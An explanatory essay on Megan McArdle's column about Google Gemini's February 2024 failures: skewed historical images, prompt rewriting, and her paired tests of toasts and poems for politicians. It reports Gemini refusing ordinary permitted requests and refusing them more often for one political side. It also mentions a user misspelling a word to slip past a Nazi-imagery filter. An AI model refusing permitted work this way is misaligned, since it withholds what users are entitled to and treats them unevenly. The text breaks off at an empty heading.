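# Megan McArdle on Google Gemini and political bias in chatbots

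## What did Gemini do in February 2024, and how did Google explain it?

Gemini is the name of Google's chatbot, a competitor of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and of the family of large language models behind it. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. In February 2024 Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of popes, American Founding Fathers and German soldiers, refused some requests for pictures of white people, and gave written answers that many readers found politically one-sided. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. On 27 February Megan McArdle, a libertarian-leaning columnist at The Washington Post, argued that the chatbot had exposed political rules that people in technology, education and the media follow without stating them. Her argument depends partly on what went wrong inside Gemini, which Google has only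 partly explained.

### The images and the pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February. In its announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, Google promised "wide-ranging visuals" and described filters against violent or sexual material and against pictures of named people. It did not mention the ethnicity or sex of the people in the pictures. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024), and began selling a stronger version, Gemini Advanced, for about $20 a month.

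Some users noticed oddities early, but complaints surged around 20 and 21 February. One person on X asked Gemini for a "1943 German Solidier", misspelling the word on purpose to get past a filter on Nazi imagery. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes the results, which appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Another account, End of Wokeness, asked for a Founding Father and posted four men in colonial dress, none of them white, one in a Native American headdress. Its request for a Viking produced a non-white man and a Black woman, and its request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. The images spread quickly, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator after it created a female pope* (2024). Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, shared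 them, and the New York Post put one on its front page.

It's hard to know how often this happened. People on X were posting the worst results they could find, and AP reporters could not verify the prompts behind them (*Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*). A Washington Post reporter who tried Gemini before the shutdown asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer and a gay couple, and got white people. The fault was real, and Google never disputed it, but the popular claim that Gemini could not draw white people at all was too strong.

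Google's communications team responded on 21 February that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a product with users around the world, but that it was "missing the mark here". The next morning the company paused all pictures of people. Demis Hassabis, head of the research division Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that he expected them back in the "next couple of weeks", as Bloomberg reported in *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). The feature took six months to return, and Google announced in *New in Gemini* in late August that paying users would get it first, with a new image model and better test sets.

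### Raghavan's two causes

Google's fullest official explanation came on 23 February from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran its search business. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) first described how the company had wanted Gemini to work. People who ask for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably don't want every picture to show the same ethnicity, but those who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

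He then gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some requests outright, "wrongly interpreting some very anodyne prompts as sensitive".

The missing exceptions in the tuning account for the Asian soldier of 1943, while excess caution accounts for the refusal to show a white family. Some independent evidence supports the claim about caution. On the day of the post, AP reporters asked Gemini for images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, and it declined all three, so its refusals were not limited to requests for white people.

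AP called Raghavan's account a "partial explanation", which seems fair. He did not name any of the notorious images. His word "tuning" can mean several quite different operations. His phrase "over time" is puzzling, because a model doesn't normally grow more cautious unless somebody retrains it or changes the software around it. Raghavan did not specify what had changed, or when.

### Where a company can shape an answer

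A company can influence what a chatbot writes or draws in four main places, which differ a lot in cost and visibility.

The company chooses the training data. A language model learns whatever patterns are in its text, and an image model learns from pictures and their captions. In *An overview of the Gemini app*, Google's own description of the product, Manyika and Hsiao (2024) wrote that Google filters this data for quality and removes content likely to lead to answers that break its policies. But filtering is imprecise and expensive when an image model learns from billions of captioned pictures, most of them from American and European websites.

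The next stage is tuning, the further training that teaches a model what to answer, what to refuse and in what tone. Developers first train the model on examples of excellent answers, which experts write or review. People then compare two or more answers and mark which they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Gemini*, Google's technical report of December 2023, already described both steps. Importantly, this training generalises. If raters consistently prefer a hedged answer on one touchy subject, the model may start hedging on subjects that no rater looked at, even if nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

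A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company's software places before every conversation, such as to be concise or to present several views on contested questions. Engineers can change it without retraining the model, but a sentence written for one kind of request also applies to all the others.

Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before it reaches the image model, usually without the user seeing the change. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had made a change "at the system level" so that its image generator DALL-E would show more varied people when a request didn't specify race or gender. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that its author saw a later version, DALL-E 3, add words to his prompts for the same purpose. Prompt rewriting is much cheaper than rebuilding a dataset, which probably explains much of its appeal.

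### A doctor and a pope

Rewriting prompts in this way can counteract skew in the pictures used to train an image model. Suppose that 85 of every 100 training pictures captioned "doctor" show a white man. (The number is invented, but the direction of the skew is well documented.) If the model reproduced that proportion, a user who asked for four pictures of a doctor would get four white men about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). Image models can also exaggerate the skew. In a Washington Post test, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew only non-white people, mostly dark-skinned, as recipients of social services, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white.

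A simple rule could add a random sex and ethnicity whenever a request mentions a person without specifying either. "A doctor" might become "a doctor who is a Black woman" one time and "a doctor who is a Korean man" the next. The rule works here because each result is a good picture of a doctor, and a user who had nobody particular in mind loses nothing.

The same rule applies to a request for "a pope". The request mentions a person but contains no word for sex or ethnicity, so the software inserts some, and the image model draws a pope who is an Indian woman. If the rule picks each sex half the time, then on average 15 of every 16 sets of four popes will include at least one woman. But the word "pope" already implies a man, because the Catholic Church bars women from the office. The rule misses this because it only checks which words are missing from the request, not what the other words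 imply.

One could add exceptions, and Raghavan's first cause amounts to an admission that Google hadn't added enough. But the exceptions quickly get complicated. A pope must be a man, but his ethnicity is less fixed. The Washington Post pointed out that several of the cardinals then considered contenders for the papacy were Black men from African countries. There is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, so one dark-skinned Viking in a crowd is defensible, but a set of pictures with no white Vikings is not. For a German soldier in 1943, the historical setting determines nearly everything about how he should look. A good rule has to account for roughly how common different appearances were in the real group at the time, and for whether the user is asking about history at all.

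### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

The worked example assumes prompt rewriting, which Raghavan did not mention. He confirmed that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people, that the tuning lacked exceptions, that the model refused too often, and that the pictures came from an image model called Imagen 2. Hassabis added that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). Neither statement identifies the mechanism, and Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions about it.

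Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to the newspaper. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or Gemini might have been generating, say, ten pictures for each request, ranking those of people with darker skin first, and showing users only the top four. Either method would produce more varied pictures of doctors, but added terms seem to explain the female pope better than sorting does. An image model trained on ordinary pictures of popes would rarely draw a woman among its ten, so sorting would usually have no such picture to promote.

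Platformer treated it as established that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. It also attributed the refusals to this rewriting, while Raghavan attributed them to excess caution. The same newsletter advertised a podcast interview with Hassabis on "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". This suggests that Gemini did rewrite prompts, but the wording is the newsletter's own.

*Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana's openly hostile article in the online publication Pirate Wires, gave by far the most detailed version, relying on anonymous Google employees. In this account, when a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model that only rewrote it. A request for an auto mechanic became prompts for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, a Black woman with a wrench and a Native American man in a hard hat. The image model then checked these prompts against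 safety policy, generated the pictures, checked those too and returned them. Google had tuned the smaller model on examples from another language model, which was given a pages-long "preamble" about diversity.

If that's right, Google was using standing instructions, tuning and prompt rewriting together, and Raghavan's word "tuning" would be accurate but leave out most of the system. The description is specific and fits the images well. But it relies on people whom nobody outside Pirate Wires can question, so prompt rewriting is best treated as very likely and the details of the pipeline as plausible.

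### The text answers

Inserting "Indian woman" into an image request doesn't explain the other half of the complaint, which concerns how the chatbot compares political movements. Users had started testing those comparisons by the time Raghavan published his post. That same Friday, Sean Davis, who runs the conservative site The Federalist, asked Gemini whether Stalin or Libs of TikTok, a right-wing social media account, had done more harm to the world. Gemini replied that it couldn't answer, according to Fox News.

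The best-known case followed over the weekend. Musk shared a screenshot in which a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Gemini replied that "it is difficult to say definitively which ideology has done more harm", and that both had had negative consequences. In another screenshot, it similarly failed to choose between Hitler and Musk's habit of posting memes. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal, in *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024), could not reproduce either exchange on Monday 26 February. That is weak evidence against the screenshots, because the reporters were using the paid version, Google said it was fixing bad answers as they came up, and a chatbot can give different replies to the same question. By the time NPR published *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, Gemini was answering that Stalin "was directly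 responsible for the deaths of millions of people", through famines, executions and labour camps.

So Google could correct an individual answer within days, but it did not explain where the original had come from. Raghavan's post covered text only with a general warning that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and "hot-button topics", and that all such models sometimes make things up. Neither point fits the Stalin answer very well, because his death toll is not a current event and Gemini hadn't invented anything. One guess is that the answer had a similar cause to the image of the pope. Manyika and Hsiao wrote that Google designs Gemini to offer multiple perspectives on subjective topics, and a model with a strong tendency toward balance might well apply it to a question that has an obvious answer. They also conceded that mistakenly refusing to answer on one side of an issue, while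 answering normally on the other, can make Gemini look biased. But this would explain evasiveness better than it explains a consistent lean to one side, and critics such as McArdle, who ran her own comparisons, cared about the lean.

In a memo to staff on the evening of 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further than Raghavan by referring to "problematic text and image responses" and conceding that some had "shown bias". Albergotti (2024) reproduced the memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave. He did not give a technical cause for the text or image failures. Albergotti, a reporter, thought that Google had made errors in fine-tuning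 and that the fault lay in the guardrails around the model, not in the model itself, but Pichai did not endorse that view in the memo.

A few days later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin took questions at a gathering in San Francisco. He blamed the images mostly on a lack of thorough testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*. Solana's sources claimed that the Gemini team had been warned about the problem before launch. If so, at least some of the testing had worked, and the team released the feature anyway. Brin was franker than either executive about Gemini's text responses. He said Google had not intended Gemini to lean left and still wasn't sure why it did in many cases.

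## What did McArdle argue, and what did she base it on?

Megan McArdle joined The Washington Post as a columnist in 2018, after writing about economics and business for The Economist, The Atlantic and Bloomberg. She has described herself as a right-leaning libertarian, but her column on Gemini began as a defence of Google.

### An understandable blunder

McArdle started writing on Friday 23 February, the day after Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, when she still found Gemini's problems "mostly amusing". In her opening paragraphs, which the news site OODA Loop reprinted, she used pictures of doctors to explain how a sensible company could end up with such problems. She argued that showing only White and Asian doctors might discourage Black and Hispanic children from joining the profession, so developers correct for the skew, and Google had overcorrected.

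McArdle wrote that a human graphics editor makes the same adjustment without thinking and also knows not to make it for Nazis, but that people take decades to develop that judgement. She wrote that Google saw ChatGPT as a threat to its core business and had perhaps rushed out a model that wasn't yet "grown up". She considered drawing too many Black Founding Fathers a fairly minor problem, but noticed that the insistence on diversity "ran in only one direction", since Gemini would draw groups made up entirely of people of colour but generally not all-White ones.

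She was just as relaxed in a remark quoted in The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?*. She said the Catholic Church might well have an African pope before long, so she didn't see why people "freak out when Gemini prematurely depicts one". In March she told the hosts of a think-tank podcast, the Technology Policy Institute's *Navigating Technological Change* (2024), that she had been ready to write that the affair was "not that big a deal". This makes her a slightly more credible witness, although she was hardly neutral, having spent years writing about what she saw as the leftward drift of American media and large companies.

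### Toasts, atrocities, essays and poems

With the image generator switched off, McArdle began putting political requests to the text model. RedState's *Even WaPo Admits Google's AI Bots Are an Absolute Disaster* (2024) quotes most of her results. Gemini "effortlessly" wrote toasts to Democratic politicians, even controversial ones such as Ilhan Omar, a congresswoman from Minnesota. It refused to write toasts to any of the elected Republicans she tried, calling them too controversial. She singled out Brian Kemp, the governor of Georgia, because he had stood up to Donald Trump over the 2020 election, so Gemini should have written him a toast if it was only avoiding people who helped Trump contest the result.

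Gemini readily condemned the Holocaust but added caveats about complexity when McArdle asked it to denounce Stalin and Mao. It praised essays in favour of abortion rights but would not praise essays against them.

She gave more examples to the Technology Policy Institute. Gemini would write a poem praising McArdle herself or either of two liberal columnists, her colleague Karen Attiah and Michelle Goldberg of The New York Times. It refused to praise two conservative columnists, Ross Douthat of the Times and George Will of the Post, on the grounds that they were too controversial. It would argue for affirmative action but not against it. She said she had spent "days" feeding it queries and had looked for the most controversial Democrats she could find.

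### How much the tests can show

McArdle's test was well designed. She kept the request the same and changed the person or position, much as researchers test employers for discrimination by sending out matching CVs under different names. A single refusal to write a toast proves very little, because Gemini was refusing all sorts of harmless requests that week. A refusal is much more informative when Gemini granted the same request for the opposing side, since general caution about politics ought to have affected both.

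The Washington Examiner's *Gemini, Google’s AI, tells very familiar lies* also reports this asymmetry, with a more closely matched pair of columnists. Its writer asked Gemini to praise Douthat's columns on abortion and then Goldberg's. Gemini declined to praise Douthat's, on the ground that favouring one viewpoint on such a contentious issue went against a "core principle" of objectivity, but praised Goldberg's for their "clarity, compassion, and unwavering defense of reproductive rights". Both columnists write for the same newspaper and the subject was the same, so their opinions probably explain the difference.

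McArdle reported no repeat trials, though, and Gemini was erratic. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains dozens of cases from that week and a warning that the same request could succeed on one try and fail on the next, so "you always have to replicate". In one set of requests for birthday toasts, Gemini complied for Elon Musk and, cautiously, for Kanye West, but refused for the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson and for Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. By Tuesday it complied for Bezos too.

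Chance is still an unlikely explanation for what McArdle found. Suppose Gemini had granted or refused each request by tossing a coin. Any one pair would favour the left a quarter of the time (½ × ½), but the chance of four pairs all doing so would be only 1 in 256. She reported at least four such pairs, and none that went the other way. The calculation assumes that she reported every pair she tried, but she didn't say how many she tried, writing "every elected Republican I tried" without giving a number.

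A more serious problem is that some of her pairs, such as the one with Kemp, don't match very well. Gemini was unusually restrictive about elections at the time. When Al Jazeera asked it for images of the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, it refused because "elections are a complex topic", according to The Week. Kemp's name appears constantly in writing about the disputed count in Georgia, so his connection to that dispute, which made him look like a safe choice to McArdle, may have triggered the refusal. But this can't explain the results for Will or Douthat, and it probably doesn't explain those for every other Republican she tried.

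The atrocities are an even looser match. The Holocaust is a single crime, while McArdle asked about the "legacies" of Stalin and Mao, which cover decades of rule. A model that tends to offer several perspectives has more to hedge about in those legacies. Comparing the Holocaust with the famine under Mao would have been a fairer test. Gemini also hedged about Hitler that weekend when users asked it to compare him with Musk, so it didn't hedge only about communists.

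A few results from other users did not divide by party. According to Infonomena's *Google's Woke A.I. Fiasco Exposes Deeper Infowarp*, Gemini wrote a poem about Nikki Haley, a Republican running for president, but refused to write one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an independent from a famous Democratic family, because it was "not supposed to generate responses that are hateful". Haley held no office at the time, so the poem about her doesn't contradict what McArdle wrote about elected Republicans, but it does show that Gemini didn't refuse to write about every Republican.

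Google was also correcting embarrassing answers while McArdle was testing Gemini, so a reader who repeated her requests a week later would have been using a different version of it. She reported no comparison with ChatGPT or any other chatbot. Her tests are therefore decent evidence that Gemini favoured the left in late February 2024, but weak evidence of how often it did so, and no evidence that it was worse than its competitors.

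### The unwritten rules

McArdle's main claim was that Gemini had made explicit a "secret code" that many people in technology, education and the media already followed. Under this code, it is usually safe to attack the right, but rarely the left. Its followers treat left-leaning sources as neutral and right-leaning ones as biased, and they put the left's wrongs in context but condemn the right's. They tolerate fiscal conservatism but consider social conservatism "beyond the pale". They define diversity by race, sex, ethnicity and gender identity, but not by "viewpoint, religiosity, social class or educational attainment".

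The list covers more than McArdle tested. She mostly asked Gemini to praise people, so the rule about attacking them is an extrapolation. The pictures support what she wrote about race and sex, but she didn't report testing whether Gemini would vary the religion or social class of the people it drew, and it's hard to see how a portrait would show someone's level of education.

The distinction between fiscal and social conservatism can account for the poem in praise of a libertarian, which simple party loyalty can't. Gemini gave similar treatment to David Henderson, a free-market economist who had worked on President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. He had read how horrible Gemini was and expected it to be just as horrible about him. He deliberately tilted his request towards praise by asking for an appreciation of himself, and received a warm tribute to "A Voice for Freedom and Free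 Markets". When he asked whether he or the liberal economist Paul Krugman was better, it declined to choose. But George Will fits this distinction poorly. He has championed limited government for decades and left the Republican Party in 2016 over Trump, so one might expect a chatbot that tolerated fiscal conservatives to tolerate him.

The best support for the rule about sources comes from outside the column. A user asked Gemini whether the government should ban various news organisations. According to Infonomena, Gemini called a ban on Fox News a complex question with strong arguments on both sides, but answered that the government "cannot censor" CNN, The Washington Post or The New York Times. The First Amendment protects all four, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons from that week.

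McArdle relied on her own familiarity with these institutions to claim that editors and professors share Gemini's habits. Even a perfect description of those habits wouldn't establish that. The Washington Examiner writer recognised the same pattern, and complained that technology companies, the media and academia profess neutral principles but drop them when the politics are reversed. The testimony of these two right-leaning journalists may well be accurate, but Gemini's behaviour gives a reader who has never noticed such rules little reason to believe that they govern a newsroom.

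### Why she welcomed the failure

McArdle wrote that she was "at a loss" to explain how Google had released a product that condemned half its customers and half the politicians who regulate it. The episode made her doubt management's basic competence. For her, it also raised "frightening questions" about how the same people had been shaping the information the public sees, and how much more they could do once large language models dominated that information. Three days earlier, Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, had approached the subject through an imagined 1956 pulp story, "The Truth Engine", about computers that can guide people to the answer to any question.

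Yet she thought that Google had done the public a favour. People can follow an unstated code for years without having to defend it, and Gemini had made this one visible. She considered it unworkable in a country that she described as roughly half Republican, and she hoped that exposure would be the first step towards replacing it with "something considerably looser". RedState misread the column as an admission by "one of the great bastions of American liberalism". It was the opinion of one columnist who had long made related complaints.

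### Damore, and the excuse that Gemini couldn't make

When the Technology Policy Institute hosts asked on 19 March what had prompted the column, McArdle soon turned to James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in 2017 over an internal memo. She said Damore had suggested that Google had fewer women engineers because women were less interested in engineering. She thought the memo "quite reasonable", if needlessly inflammatory in places. Her summary is gentler than the memo itself, which also argued that biological differences between men and women partly explained the gap, a claim that many of his colleagues objected to.

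McArdle cited the firing as an early case of a pattern that people kept telling her she couldn't prove. Every firing has its own particulars, and Google said this one happened because parts of the memo broke its code of conduct. Anyone who suspected a political motive had to argue about what the managers were thinking. She said people are good at finding a specific rule that allows their own side to do something and forbids it to the other, and that it's hard to get anyone to admit it. But "The AI isn't that smart," she said. It would show the bias openly, and Google could no longer deny it.

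This isn't quite right, because Gemini did make excuses. When asked about Douthat's abortion columns, it gave just the kind of rationalisation she described, citing a neutral-sounding principle that it abandoned on the next request. The bias was hard to deny because anyone could put the reversed question to the chatbot seconds later and compare the answers. Nobody could run a similar test to see whether Google would have let Damore keep his job if he had written the opposite memo.

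### Fear or a blind spot

McArdle gave two explanations for the slant on the podcast. She said Google had chosen to offend the rightmost half of the population to avoid offending the "leftmost 5%", and wondered which activists and noisy employees the company was afraid of. She called this speculation. The 5% figure is rhetoric, since she cited no survey, and it's unclear how many Americans of any political persuasion would be upset by a toast to Brian Kemp.

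Later in the conversation she suggested that Google's testers had missed the problem. They had tried the questions that were "top of mind", checking for the bad answers they already worried about, and "didn't invert it". She compared them to social psychologists who had found that conservatives were more authoritarian than liberals. In her account, those researchers had asked whether people should defer to priests and police officers, and the result flipped when somebody asked about public health experts and environmentalists instead. She didn't think the psychologists had rigged their questions on purpose. It's very hard to think of the question that would prove you wrong, and probably harder when all your colleagues would ask the same ones.

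If Google was afraid of its activists, somebody knew that the product would offend conservatives and accepted that, but if the testers never reversed their questions, perhaps nobody knew. Both explanations could be true of different people in a company of Google's size, and fear might stop a tester from proposing an awkward question. McArdle didn't say which she thought had mattered more. She was similarly imprecise about how the bias arose. She said that Google had "programmed bias into its AI", which sounds like a decision, but also that these models pick up subtle cues, which could happen without one.

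Developers could help address this blind spot by testing the mirror image of every politically loaded request before launch, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a mirror image. A toast to a Republican governor is a fair counterpart to a toast to a Democratic one. But no sane developer would want a chatbot to treat a request for an essay excusing the Holocaust like a request for one condemning it. People with different politics will disagree about many cases in between, such as affirmative action or the legacy of communism.

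McArdle discussed this kind of difficulty with the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *What Does "Unbiased" Mean in the Digital World?* (2024), released on 25 March. Starting from Gemini, they talked about when Western societies rely on fixed rules and when on people's judgement, and about why no technical fix will finally settle the problem of bias in AI. The graphics editor in her column illustrates the difference between rules and judgement. "Show a range of people" is a rule, but knowing to exempt the Nazis takes judgement. A company can follow the rule "Treat both sides the same" without using any judgement, by having its chatbot refuse everyone. Scott Wallsten, one of the Technology Policy Institute hosts, thought Gemini was already heading that way by mid-March, saying "it just won't answer a lot of questions about anything".

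## Did the slant come from Google's politics, from haste or from the way models are trained?

Most of the people who tried to explain Gemini's slant in early 2024 either wrote before McArdle's column appeared or didn't mention it. Ross Douthat and the technology writer Ben Thompson, who both published before she did, blamed the politics of the people in charge. There seems to be no published rebuttal of her column, but several outlets quoted it and one commentator repeated her test.

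### How others used the column

RedState repeated McArdle's criticism of Google but left out her opening defence of the company, and added that it had a long history of hostility to conservatives. The Week quoted her charitable remark about the pope and counted her among observers who took the images "in stride". Each represented part of her view fairly, but a reader would hardly guess that they were quoting the same person. The Flip Side, a newsletter that collects opinions from the left and the right, placed her with neither side and printed a long extract under the heading "A libertarian's take".

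In *Google's Problems Are Worse Than I Thought*, a post on the conservative site Hot Air, Ed Morrissey (2024) tried McArdle's poem test himself. Gemini had praised McArdle and David Brooks, a moderate conservative at The New York Times, but not George Will, who she said was "only a smidge to my right". She thought she had found the line at which a person became too controversial to compliment.

Morrissey's results were more mixed. Gemini refused to write about Don Lemon, a former CNN host whom many conservatives regard as a liberal partisan, because he was "controversial", but it wrote six stanzas about the CNN anchor Jake Tapper. It said that praising Morrissey himself wouldn't be appropriate, then praised him in five couplets. Three requests are too few to overturn McArdle's findings, but the refusal for Lemon suggests that Gemini was partly responding to how much controversy surrounded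 a person, and that being on the right was one of several things that could make someone controversial.

Any explanation of the slant has to account for why Gemini's errors mostly favoured the left and why Google did not catch them before launch.

### Google's politics

Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google of timidity. He thought it was bad enough if the company was altering pictures of the past because it was "scared of being criticized". He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's text answers. Gemini wouldn't help promote meat, write a brief for fossil fuels or even help sell a goldfish, and he saw a "consistent viewpoint" in these responses. The statistician Nate Silver had called it "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors". Thompson reasoned that a company that only wanted to avoid trouble would not express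 such opinions openly.

Thompson's explanation draws on the psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied how organisations turn the beliefs behind their early success into assumptions that nobody questions. He gives the example of Microsoft, which had dominated for years with Windows. Its employees celebrated a new phone system by parading hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry around their campus, when nearly everyone else could see that Microsoft's phones were doomed. He thought Google's search monopoly had sheltered its staff in the same way, until some of them felt obliged to tell users what to believe. He wanted Google to remove the employees pursuing a political programme and the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

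Google's politics would explain both the direction of the errors and the failure to catch them, because people who share an outlook tend to build it into a product and aren't surprised to see it there. Silver pointed out that asking for a picture of Vikings is "the base case, not an edge case", so even light testing should have revealed the problem.

But Thompson's evidence about Google is weak. He cites a leaked video of a staff meeting after the 2016 election, in which executives expressed dismay at the result. Google replied that nobody at the meeting had suggested that politics affected its products. The video is decent evidence of what the executives thought about the election, but it doesn't show who tuned Gemini, or how. And if Solana's sources were right that someone had warned the Gemini team, at least some people inside the company saw the problem, which isn't what one would expect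 from Schein's theory.

Stewart Baker (2024), a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, argued more bluntly in *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that the images "were not errors" but deliberate efforts to give users what Google thought they should want. He's partly right. Google did intend to show a range of people, and if it was adding words to prompts, an engineer had to set that up on purpose. But nobody who wanted to promote diversity would choose to do it with Black Nazis, and Baker had to cite "hubris and incompetence" to explain how the intention led to that result.

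The Economist made a similar claim about Gemini's text, arguing in a passage that Econlib quotes that the model had "clearly been deliberately calibrated" to produce answers such as the one about Hitler and Musk. Its reason was that the model wasn't making anything up. That doesn't follow, because deliberate tuning generalises and can produce many answers that nobody chose.

Douthat focused less on how the slant arose than on how much it mattered. He largely shared what he called "the typical conservative reaction", the belief that Gemini had revealed what powerful people really think. But he noted that users could laugh at Gemini and go elsewhere, which should limit the damage if chatbots remained a supercharged form of search. He found it much less funny that "fools and commissars" were in charge if the chatbots' makers were right that they were building something "nearly godlike".

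### Haste and overcorrection

The Flip Side also reprinted extracts from two writers who looked for the cause elsewhere. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that Pichai was "too obsessed with growth" and was neglecting proper checks, not that he had caught "the woke mind virus". Her evidence was Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, which had made factual errors in its own marketing demonstration. An employee had called it "worse than useless: please do not launch" on an internal message board, and many of the 7,000 colleagues who saw the message agreed, but managers launched it anyway. This explains much of how Gemini came to be released, since it suggests that Google had competent internal critics and was willing to overrule them.

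Olson also thought Google had done "a shoddy job overcorrecting on tech that used to skew racist". One of the company's photo tools had earlier labelled some Black people as apes. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024), in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, relied on Olson's account to argue that Google wasn't trying to erase white people from history. She noted that Olson had linked to a 2021 story about Google searches for "beautiful skin" and "professional hairstyles", which returned too many white people. mathbabe's *Google’s mistake with Gemini* (2024) gives one reason such skews recur even at careful companies. Firms that respect privacy collect pictures only from people who consent, typically their own employees, so a firm dominated by white men ends up with a "pale male" dataset.

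Chris Gilliard wrote in The Atlantic that the diverse Nazis and the photo labels were "two sides of the same coin", because in both cases users discovered a racist flaw that Google's staff should have found. He expected any fix to be temporary, since algorithms "inevitably perpetuate one kind of bias or another". In *Has Google gone too woke?*, Gary Marcus blamed crude guardrails and noted that the original ChatGPT had the same problem.

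Overcorrection explains the direction of the slant in the images, since Google was trying to correct an excess of white men. It's a weaker explanation for the text, because nobody had complained that chatbots were too willing to praise Republicans. The closest equivalent is the fear of racist or sexist answers. Overcorrecting for those might make a chatbot wary of social conservatives, but it's hard to see how it would make one refuse to praise Brian Kemp. Haste doesn't explain the slant either, because a rushed team ought to make mistakes in both directions. Gilliard's point that some bias is inevitable gives no reason to expect one bias over another.

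Brown didn't claim the text was neutral. She cited Tracking AI, a site that puts political statements to chatbots. When the site's founder, Maxim Lott, suggested to Gemini that charity was better than social security for helping disadvantaged people, Gemini strongly disagreed. Brown thought people inevitably shape these tools, and that the best remedy was a choice of chatbots with different leanings.

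### What chatbots learn from their data

The economist Pierre Lemieux argued in the Econlib post that companies in general, not only Google, train chatbots to avoid shocking people who hold dominant opinions, especially in intellectual and activist circles. In his account, the data already favour those opinions because ordinary people rarely write for the public and popular intellectuals produce more text than contrarian ones.

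He had tested Microsoft's Copilot on 26 February, asking for a good argument against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and then for one in favour. Copilot wrote both, but it followed the argument against with a rebuttal, while it introduced the argument in favour as "compelling" and added another benefit at the end. This was a single conversation, but it allows a comparison with a competitor, which McArdle's tests did not. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Brin also said that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply would find answers that "feel far left". As a Google founder, Brin had an interest in saying so, but he was probably right.

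If chatbots from rival companies lean the same way, Google's own culture can't be the main cause. That weakens Thompson's argument more than McArdle's, because McArdle was describing technology, education and the media as a whole.

Some of the slant might be accuracy. Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, asked an AI system about climate change and whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and got answers that matched the scientific consensus and the economic evidence but would annoy most Republican politicians. He cited the comedian Stephen Colbert's joke that "reality has a well-known liberal bias". Accuracy is a reasonable explanation for the answers to factual questions like his, but it can't explain the toasts and poems, because no fact makes it correct to praise Michelle Goldberg and refuse to praise Douthat.

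*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (David Rozado, 2024) measured how widespread the lean was, using tests run shortly before the scandal. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, including an early Gemini, and ran each test 10 times per chatbot, for a total of 2,640 runs. On the Political Compass, whose two scales run from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones, left of centre on both. Most of the other tests gave similar results, but most chatbots came out as centrists on the Nolan Test.

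Rozado then tested five base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet tuned. They scored close to the centre, but he called the result inconclusive, so it doesn't establish that tuning creates the slant. Base models aren't built to answer questions, and 42 percent of their responses were invalid. Rozado used software to classify the answers, and his own reading of a sample agreed with it only 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the chatbots. Answers picked at random also score near the centre.

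He did show that tuning can easily shift a model's politics. He trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets of left-leaning text, including articles from The New Yorker, and another on about 32,000 snippets of right-leaning text, including articles from National Review. Each copy shifted in the expected direction. But he warned against treating his results as evidence that companies were deliberately giving their models a political slant. The slant could be an unintended result of the instructions companies give the people who rate answers, or of cultural norms that the model extends to politics.

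Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, presented these findings to readers of The New York Times and put the cost of the experiment at about $2,000. He thought that Gemini Advanced, which came out after Rozado's tests, was probably further left than any of the models in them, but that its creators had not meant it to go that far. He also noticed that models from the same company could differ considerably, as when one of three Meta models tested as "Establishment Liberal" and another as "Ambivalent Right". If a company were deliberately steering its models' politics, the models would presumably have come out alike.

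On Mowshowitz's account, shared politics could produce a slant without anyone planning it. If a mildly left-wing view of settled science or misinformation seems normal to the people who tune a model, tuning can spread that slant to other subjects.

### Before and after tuning

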